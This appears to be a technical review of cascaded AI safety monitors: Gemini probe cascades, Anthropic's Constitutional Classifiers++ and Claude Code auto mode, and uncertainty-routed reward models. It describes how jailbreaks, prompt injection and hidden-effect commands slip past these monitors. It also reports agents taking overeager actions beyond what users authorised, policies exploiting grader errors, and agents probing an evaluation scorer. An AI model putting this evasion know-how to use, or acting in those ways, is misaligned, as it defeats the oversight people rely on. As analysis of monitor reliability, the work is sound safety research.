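The cascade makes fewer errors than either model because each handles the prompts on which it is more reliable. If the probe also deferred the other 920 prompts, Flash would make 14 errors on them instead of the probe's 10, raising the total to 20. This is an example of Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule for two fallible models.

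To compute the cascade's confidence interval, Kramár and colleagues approximate its error as a weighted average of the two models' errors, with the deferral rate as Flash's weight. In this example, the approximation gives 25.5 errors instead of 16. A weighted average can't be lower than both of the errors it averages, so the approximation leaves out the effect that makes the cascade useful, which is that it can make fewer errors than either model alone.

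The published results therefore don't show how often the probe disagrees with Flash on accepted prompts. A company that wanted to reproduce Flash's verdicts would have to measure that separately.

### A tuned threshold on other kinds of prompt

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested on prompts that differed from those used to train the probes and set their thresholds. The selected probe and the simple averaging probe each kept the same threshold throughout:

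| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
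| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The averaging causes the failure on long prompts. The ordinary long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up one part in 18,000 of the average, so the score is almost the same as for the code alone. The averaging probe's false alarm rate fell on long prompts, from 1.1% to 0.5%, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought that the monitor had improved.

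Taking a maximum instead can cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because a longer prompt gives more chances for some harmless token to score high. One probe that summed the highest token score from each of 20 learned detectors raised false alarms on 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones. The selected probe avoids both problems fairly well by averaging scores within short windows before taking the maximum.

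Training on long prompts also works. On long-context attacks, it cut the miss rate of a standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, from 88% to 1.3%, but the training cost was 22 times as high. Developers can do this only for a shift they know about and can reproduce in training data.

The selected probe did worst on the automated red-teaming set, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten short attacks as stories. The probe missed 183 of 431, or 42%. If an operator had calibrated on 431 ordinary short attacks and the probe had missed 8.6% of them, the binomial bound would have put the true miss rate at no more than about 11%, with 95% confidence. That bound would have been valid for new attacks of the same kind, but the miss rate on the rewritten attacks was almost four times the bound.

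Deferral might not have caught these misses. A prompt reaches Flash only if its score falls inside the band, and an attack that scores like ordinary traffic falls below it. The cascade results are weighted totals, so they don't show how many of the 183 would have reached Flash. Even sending all 431 prompts to Flash would have left 89 attacks undetected.

### No guarantee against users who adapt

Kramár and colleagues claim no finite-sample guarantee for their thresholds. They minimise the observed error and add no margin for an unlucky validation set.

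Even the red-teaming set is easier to handle than a determined attacker, because it contains a fixed prompt for each attack. In separate experiments, Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve the attacking model's instructions. This raised the share of single attempts that both passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer from 20% to 26%. A user can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are consistently harder than others, but a per-prompt miss rate clearly understates what a persistent user can achieve.

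They conclude that the techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite recent work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible. They present probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures aimed at individual users.

A monitor that reads only prompts can also miss harmful instructions when the model acts as an agent, because they can arrive in an email or web page that the agent reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language-model monitors on such cases. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while those that assessed the agent's own actions reached 0.99. The paper did not test activation probes, so the comparison suggests applying a probe to the agent's actions but does not show how well it would perform.

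### What Google has deployed

The Gemini 2.5 models in these experiments date from 2025. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of cyber-misuse probes in Gemini products, but the cascade's error rates come from offline tests.

Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026. Google says that monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop execution when needed (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three real-time layers against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and its context, the second uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning. The internal components could be activation probes, but the article doesn't identify them or mention a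 deferral band.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a two-stage check for the commands that Gemini's agents run. A fast, rule-based path comes first, followed by a language model that vets commands. Because the first stage uses written rules, it has no learned confidence score to calibrate.

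## Escalating only what looks suspicious: two Anthropic systems

The probe in the Gemini cascade can flag a prompt without consulting the language model. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built two monitors whose first stage can clear an input but can't block one. Anything that looks suspicious goes to a second, more careful stage, which makes the decision. This one-sided escalation needs one threshold instead of two.

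### How the errors combine

A violation gets through in one of two ways: the first stage clears it, or the first stage escalates it and the second stage passes it. Let m₁ be the share of violations that the first stage clears, and m₂ the share of escalated violations that the second stage passes. The total miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂

If the stages miss 2% and then 5% of what reaches them, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%.

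A harmless input, however, gets blocked only if both stages flag it, so their false alarm rates multiply. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic and the second stage blocks 1% of that, the overall false alarm rate is 0.055 × 0.01 = 0.055%.

A better second stage can therefore remove any number of false alarms, but it can't catch a violation it never receives. Even a perfect second stage would leave the total miss rate at 2%. Operators set the first threshold low because a false alarm at the first stage adds only one call to the second, while the second stage can't correct a miss.

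With a million inputs and 1,000 violations, these rates produce about 56,000 escalations. The cascade blocks 931 violations and about 550 harmless inputs. It misses the other 69 violations, including 20 that the first stage never escalated. Those 20 are only 0.002% of the traffic the first stage cleared, so they would barely change the selective disagreement.

The second stage's rates in this calculation apply only to escalated inputs, so an operator can't measure them by testing the second stage alone on ordinary traffic. Suppose the second stage, used alone, falsely blocks 0.1% of harmless inputs. If its mistakes were independent of the first stage's, the cascade would block 5.5% of 0.1%, or 0.0055%. But the two stages probably tend to make mistakes on the same harmless inputs. If the first stage escalates every harmless input that the second stage would block, the cascade's false alarm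 rate stays at 0.1%, and the first stage only saves money.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stops Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It guards against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The name comes from a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate synthetic training examples.

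The previous generation had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's response. This arrangement was weak against exchanges that look harmful only when the prompt and response are read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt, then checks the response in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it, with the prompt as context. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that uses less.

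| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

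The first cascade used a language model about a third as large as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first uses 0.33 on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Much of the reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier alone came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which had already cut compute by a factor of three.

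Replacing the small model with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute, removes that 77%, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% nearly halves the rest. These two changes account for the whole drop from 27.8% to 3.5%. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

### Training the probe on whole exchanges

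The probe reads activations from every layer and gives each token a score. Its training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. A response that ends with dangerous instructions may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained to flag every token of it would learn to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also weight the training loss at each position t by

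wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position. In a harmful exchange, positions that already look harmless get little weight, so the probe isn't penalised for passing the opening sentences. In a harmless exchange, the most suspicious position gets the most weight, so a confident false alarm is penalised heavily. That suits a monitor that reads a response as it appears, because one flag ends the response.

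The main probe experiments used graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 as labels, so the probe learned to imitate a classifier that takes more compute to run. The final system uses a different classifier as its second stage, built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well as the graded scores.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people had tried to break the safeguards, attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time. This was almost as good as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. At the threshold used in that test, the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The deployed probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so its threshold is presumably much lower, and it should miss fewer of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many it misses.

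### Combining the two scores

For an escalated exchange, the system doesn't simply adopt the exchange classifier's verdict. It computes

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so 0 means even odds. Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0 (the actual threshold may differ). If the probe's score is 2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier's is −2 (12%), z is 0.2 and the system refuses. If the classifier's score is instead −4 (about 2%), z is −0.7 and the response continues. When the probe's score is positive, the classifier can prevent a refusal only if its score is further below 0 than the probe's is above it.

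The combination helps because the two models make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

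### Refusals and red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's verdicts without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared about 99% of those exchanges, leaving 0.05% of traffic that the system would have refused. Some of those exchanges may have been real attacks, so harmless refusals would have been at most 0.05% of traffic.

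Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate published for the original classifiers. The improvement is smaller against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the previous generation, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more often than either the exchange classifier alone or the cascade with a small language model, so the probe helped mainly by reducing compute.

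To test robustness, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a single strategy that extracted answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In about 1,700 hours, red-teamers found one such attack on the final system and none that extracted all eight answers. They also found no attack that extracted all eight from the cascade with a small language model, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

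The final system had a vulnerability rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation, but these rates are based on only 1 and 13 events. If both systems were equally vulnerable and every query were an independent attempt, there would be about a 15% chance of finding so few on the final system. Anthropic also changed the reward structure and half of the questions between campaigns. I think the results better support the claim that the final system is about as robust as the ones that use more compute than the claim that it is the most robust of the four.

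### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's second cascade checks actions instead of conversations. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each risky step, and users approved 93% of these requests, often without much attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a monitor that makes these decisions for the user.

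Fixed rules come first. They allow actions that only read information and edits to files inside the user's project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier with two stages:

1. A filter answers with a single token, yes or no, on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, a reasoning stage considers the same action step by step and decides.

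At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the first-stage grader and the second-stage evaluator. The prompts are identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation that the first stage used for reading. The cascade therefore saves only the computation needed to reason about actions that the first stage clears.

Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions. Neither reads the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, or the results of the agent's commands, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic tried including both, performance on dangerous actions got worse. One drawback of leaving them out is that the classifier can't tell where the agent got a detail that the user never mentioned, such as the number of a job to cancel.

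Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. The bottom row applies the formulas above to those figures.

| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic exfiltration missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning stage, on escalated actions | 4.7% | 11% | 4.0% |

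The real traffic came from Anthropic's employees. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something in its way. The exfiltration cases are generated attempts to send private data outside the company.

The reasoning stage removed 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also let through many dangerous actions that the filter had caught. On overeager actions, it caused more of the misses than the filter did. Anthropic found that in these misses the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

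The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. It corresponds to nine misses, which gives a binomial upper bound of about 28% with 95% confidence. The filter's 6.6% can't be a simple count, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions. It may be an average over several runs.

The session continues after the system blocks an action. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and a human takes over after three denials in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the agent also gets further attempts, so the risk over a session is higher than the miss rate for a single action, as it was for persistent users of Gemini.

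### Actions that the classifier can't judge

The fixed rules, too, can only clear an action or pass it on, and no later stage checks a harmful action they clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to leave the task's scope unclear, such as a request to clean up old jobs when some belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that the rules allowed without calling the classifier.

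The rules cleared 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%), and the classifier passed 64 of the remaining 91 (70%). The formula for one-sided escalation gives a total miss rate of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 81%, which matches the rate Ji and colleagues report. Improving the classifier alone could not have brought that rate below 36%.

They stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their requests placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as possible, which rarely happens in ordinary work. The labels came from another Claude model, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50. Still, the two results show how much a miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are tested.

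Both stages are also limited because a command's text doesn't always show what the command will do, and reasoning about the text for longer can't supply that information. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it calls. They built tasks with harm hidden in this way and tested six existing systems on them, including auto mode with a different model as its classifier. With each of the six, harm occurred in at least 35% of the dangerous tasks. The rate fell to 7.8% with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges the observed effects.

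### Auto mode and human approvers

Auto mode replaces a human reviewer, so the practical comparison is with how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

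Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, so asking these testers to review its approvals would have caught about 5% of its misses. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This shows that auto mode is better than inattentive approval, but not that it matches a careful reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic ran the comparison before making auto mode the default, and reports no false alarm rate for either auto mode or the testers. In March it had said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

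Tests against attackers gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using instructions planted in material the agent reads. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the classifier had few attacks to stop. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a bypass that usually worked in a small sample. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort measure and not a security guarantee.

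### Keeping or discarding the first score

Once auto mode's filter escalates an action, the filter's answer has no further effect. The reasoning stage judges the same input from scratch, and an action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so the cascade can't catch anything that the reasoning stage alone would have passed. Constitutional Classifiers++ combines the probe's score with the exchange classifier's, giving the probe slightly more than half the weight, so it can refuse an exchange that the exchange classifier alone would have passed.

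Each choice suits its system. The probe reads Claude's activations while the exchange classifier reads text, so the probe's score adds information to the classifier's. Auto mode's two stages use the same model and the same text, so the filter's answer is only a quicker judgment by the model that then reasons more carefully. The filter is also deliberately biased towards blocking, so counting its answer in the final decision would bring back some of the false alarms that the reasoning stage is meant to remove.

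### Disagreement on cleared traffic

Neither system's published results include the selective disagreement between its stages. In the December trial the probe cleared about 94.5% of exchanges, and auto mode's filter cleared about 91.5% of harmless actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these the second stage would have blocked. The published miss rates come from attacks and dangerous actions that somebody had already collected. The 52 overeager actions, for example, came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed.

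Random audits of cleared traffic would supply the missing number with modest extra compute. To show with 95% confidence that the exchange classifier would flag at most 0.01% of cleared exchanges, Anthropic would need to run it on about 30,000 of them and find no flags. The system already sends 55,000 of every million exchanges to that classifier.

The result would depend on which verdict serves as the reference. If the probe gives a cleared exchange a score of −3, the combined score can exceed 0 only if the exchange classifier's score is above 3.7, which corresponds to a 98% probability of harm. The combined verdict would therefore rarely disagree with the probe, even on exchanges that the classifier alone scores as probably harmful. In auto mode, agreement between the filter and the reasoning stage would also be weak evidence, because both read the same text. The reasoning stage would probably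 clear the same commands with hidden effects, and finding those would take an evaluator that observes what the commands do.

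## Training a policy against the cascade: a reward model backed by a strong judge

The cascades described so far decide whether to block an output, but the model that wrote it doesn't learn from the verdict. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a cascade's verdicts to train a language model. Their fast grader is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores responses during reinforcement learning. Reward models are easily misled by style. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a grader notices small errors of content despite misleading style, a leading reward model picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, picked it 78.9% of the time. Calling DeepSeek-R1 for every comparison would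 have made training too slow, so Xu and colleagues call it only when the reward model is uncertain.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Most reward models score one response at a time. Preference data can't fully determine these scores, because adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Two reward models can therefore give very different scores without either being wrong, so the difference between them is a poor measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a pairwise model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates how much better the first response is than the second.

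They built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6,766 human preference pairs. Its final layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. For each comparison, the network produces a vector of features φ. The layer then works as follows:

1. It computes a raw estimate g by multiplying the features by learned weights.
2. After training, one more pass over the training pairs builds the matrix Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the model's own predicted probability for training pair i and τ is a small constant.
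3. For a new comparison, it computes the uncertainty u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), with λ = 10, and returns d = g/u as the estimated difference in reward.

The uncertainty u depends on how much similar material the model saw in training. Suppose that m training pairs have the same features as the new comparison, the model gave each of them even odds, and no other pair is similar. Then u is about √(1 + 40/m), which is 2.2 for 10 such pairs, 1.3 for 58, and 1.02 for 1,000. With no such pairs, u is about 100.

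The cascade defers a comparison when u exceeds a threshold, whatever the value of d. This differs from Chow's rule, which defers when the verdict is likely to be wrong. If people are evenly split between two familiar responses, d is near zero and u is low, so the reward model decides the comparison. Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a judge can't settle a question on which people really disagree, but may well know more than the reward model about unfamiliar responses.

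### How verdicts become a training signal

During training, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs. The reward model grades each pair or defers it to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict counts as +2, 0 or −2. The advantage of a response is its average difference in reward from the other three:

Aᵢ = (dᵢ₁ + … + dᵢ₄)/3, leaving out dᵢᵢ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward model prefers response 1 to response 2 by 0.5 and to response 3 by 1.0. The comparison with response 4 is unfamiliar, so DeepSeek-R1 decides it and prefers response 4, which contributes −2 to response 1's total. The advantage of response 1 is then (0.5 + 1.0 − 2)/3 = −0.17. If the reward model had kept that comparison and wrongly preferred response 1 by 1.5, the advantage would have been +1.0, and this single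 error would have made response 1 more likely instead of less likely.

### Routing by uncertainty and at random

Xu and colleagues compared their cascade with one that sent the same number of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 but chose them at random. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench:

| Comparisons deferred | All, by uncertainty | All, at random | Hard subset, by uncertainty | Hard subset, at random |
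|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain comparisons, so the number of calls understates the computing time they used. Routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing for the same computing time. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

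On both benchmarks, the reward model's accuracy fell as u rose, a trend far too strong to be chance. The averages in the table allow a rough comparison on each side of the threshold. Deferring the most uncertain 44% of comparisons raised accuracy by 13.9 points, so DeepSeek-R1 was about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those. Deferring the other 56% as well added 6.2 points, so DeepSeek-R1 was about 11 points more accurate there. Because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the reward model must have been wrong on at least about 11% of the comparisons it kept. On RewardBench, with the same threshold, the gap on the comparisons it kept was only about one point.

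The gains after training are much less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained without a judge won 28.1% of comparisons against an older GPT-4. With uncertainty routing it won between 28.9% and 29.8%, and with random routing between 26.5% and 28.5%. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds, both on Arena-Hard and on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval. But each Arena-Hard figure has a confidence interval of about two points either way. When random routing sent 6% of comparisons to the judge, the policy scored lower than with no judge at all, which is probably noise.

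These scores measure finished policies, so they don't show whether the accepted verdicts became less reliable during training. But a threshold of 1.30 deferred 44% of comparisons on RM-Bench and only 9% in training, so 91% of the comparisons used to train the policy relied on the reward model's verdict.

### What the policy gains at the threshold

Suppose for simplicity that the cascade either approves or rejects each output, and that the evaluator is always right. A bad output then receives a reward only when the grader decides the case itself and wrongly approves it, because the evaluator would reject it. Among bad outputs, training therefore favours those that look familiar enough to avoid deferral and good enough to win approval. If the grader would wrongly reject a good output, the policy gains by making the output unusual enough to be deferred.

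In Xu and colleagues' cascade, a verdict from DeepSeek-R1 gives a reward of at most 2, but the published formula does not cap the reward model's estimate. A confident error by the reward model could therefore earn a higher reward than the judge's approval.

This can happen even if the policy doesn't know about the threshold, but more capable agents may look for such information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July seemed mainly aimed at learning how their evaluation's scorer worked.

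### Two limits on how far errors can spread

Let q be the share of outputs that the learned grader wrongly approves without deferring to the judge when the operator calibrates the cascade, and suppose q is 1%. How large this share can become after optimisation depends on the kind of optimisation.

The simplest kind is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen output can be wrongly approved only if at least one of the n outputs is, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or at most nq. With q = 1% and 16 outputs, the exact limit is 14.9% and the simpler bound is 16%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the full distribution of the chosen output. The formula implies that selection can make any single output at most n times as likely as before.

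Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so no such factor applies. Researchers usually measure the change by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the new policy is D nats from the calibrated one, the new share s of wrongly approved outputs must satisfy

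s · ln(s/q) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

The left side is the divergence when we record only whether each output is wrongly approved, and discarding information can't increase a divergence. With q = 1% and D = 2, the largest possible s is about 58%. A policy reaches it by making every wrongly approved output 58 times as likely and every other output about 0.42 times as likely. If D reaches ln(1/q), about 4.6 nats, every output the policy writes could be wrongly approved.

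Best-of-16 selection also changes the policy, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the original is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats. A policy trained by other means could reach a share of about 55% at that divergence, compared with 15% for best-of-16. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few outputs become vastly more common.

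Better calibration helps much more against best-of-n than against a policy that has moved 2 nats. If the operator reduces q from 1% to 0.1%, the limit for best-of-16 falls from 16% to 1.6%, but the limit at 2 nats falls only from 58% to 39%. To guarantee a share below 2% at 2 nats, q would have to be less than one in 10⁴⁵, which no calibration set could show. A certificate for the original policy is therefore nearly useless on its own for a trained policy, even one that has moved only 2 nats.

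Most training of this kind subtracts a penalty from the reward, weighted by β, for diverging from the original policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If wrongly approved outputs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, a β of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a wrongly approved output by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which would make the factor e¹⁰⁰, so stopping training early would restrain the policy far more than the penalty.

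### Why the worst case often doesn't happen

Both limits assume that wrongly approved outputs receive more reward than all others, but good outputs often receive just as much. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n selection with a grader that outputs only yes or no, and shows that the share of errors among approved outputs doesn't depend on n.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, and the grader approves all of them but also wrongly approves another 1%. If we sample many outputs and choose at random among those the grader approves, the chosen output is bad about 2% of the time (1/51). Now suppose the task is hard and only 1% of outputs are good, while the grader still wrongly approves another 1%. Among 16 outputs, the chance that the grader approves at least one is 28%, and half of these approvals are wrong. The chosen output is therefore wrongly approved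 about 14% of the time, close to the worst case. The limit matters most on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds honestly.

Graded scores make the problem worse because selection then favours the largest overestimates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this pattern in models that control robots. Sampling among the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, reduced the problem only modestly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that a reward model's average accuracy mostly reflects its accuracy on outputs that selection never chooses. A calibration set drawn from ordinary outputs has the same weakness.

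### What happened in training runs

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect grader of arithmetic answers. With random errors, or when the grader always rejected correct answers in a certain format, training was slower but ended almost as well. Consistently approving certain kinds of wrong answer could do much more harm. When the grader approved every answer within a certain distance of the right one, the share of wrong answers it approved rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, which left little training signal to improve the policy. In another run, the grader approved any answer containing a particular word, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

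The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the grader approved by keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The grader then started with fewer errors, but training ended worse. In the experiments with words and phrases, the outcome depended more on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Rare behaviour that accompanied wrong answers usually faded, so a 1% share can also shrink.

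Naturally occurring grader errors had a milder effect in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. A short set of about three tests per programming task served as the grader, and a long set of about 105 served as the reference. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed the long set went from 14.5% to 15.2%, a change consistent with no trend. Training on the long set instead of the short one improved performance on new tasks by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

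Zhang's explanation resembles the calculation for yes-or-no graders. When a group of attempts includes both correct and wrongly approved programs, both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrongly approved ones. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and sampling them before training predicted well which tasks would have the most wrongly approved programs. The three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

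*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also found no growth in errors, this time with a language-model judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 steps. Longer runs with other graders deteriorated. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained to satisfy medical rubrics improved on a trusted measure until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. The trusted score then fell while the training score rose to 72%, so a 100-step run on that task would have ended before the decline began.

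*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these differences. It finds that training amplifies a wrong answer if the grader approves it on many prompts and suppresses one that the grader rejects on most prompts, even if the overall error rate is the same. This fits Egashira and colleagues' planted words, which earned a reward on every prompt, and Zhang's test errors, each confined to one task. By this account, an operator should worry more about a grader's tendency to favor a general style than about its scattered mistakes.

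None of these graders could defer, so the results describe a learned grader that grades every case itself. A cascade would catch some of the errors, depending on whether the grader's uncertainty is high on those cases.

### Novel outputs and familiar errors

Distance-based uncertainty is well suited to catching outputs unlike anything in the training data. In Xu and colleagues' tests, u was consistently higher on the two benchmarks than on data resembling the reward model's training set. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied a related idea to best-of-n selection by lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs. Quality then kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell. Much of the harm from heavy optimisation seems to come from outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

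But the reward model can be wrong about familiar pairs. The formula for Σ includes the features of the training pairs and the model's predictions, but no human labels, so if the model has learned the wrong rule from 1,000 similar pairs, u is as low as it would be if the rule were correct. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The policy exploited this persistently until training collapsed. Since the reward model had learned this preference from its training data, such responses were presumably familiar, and a threshold on u would not have sent them to the judge.

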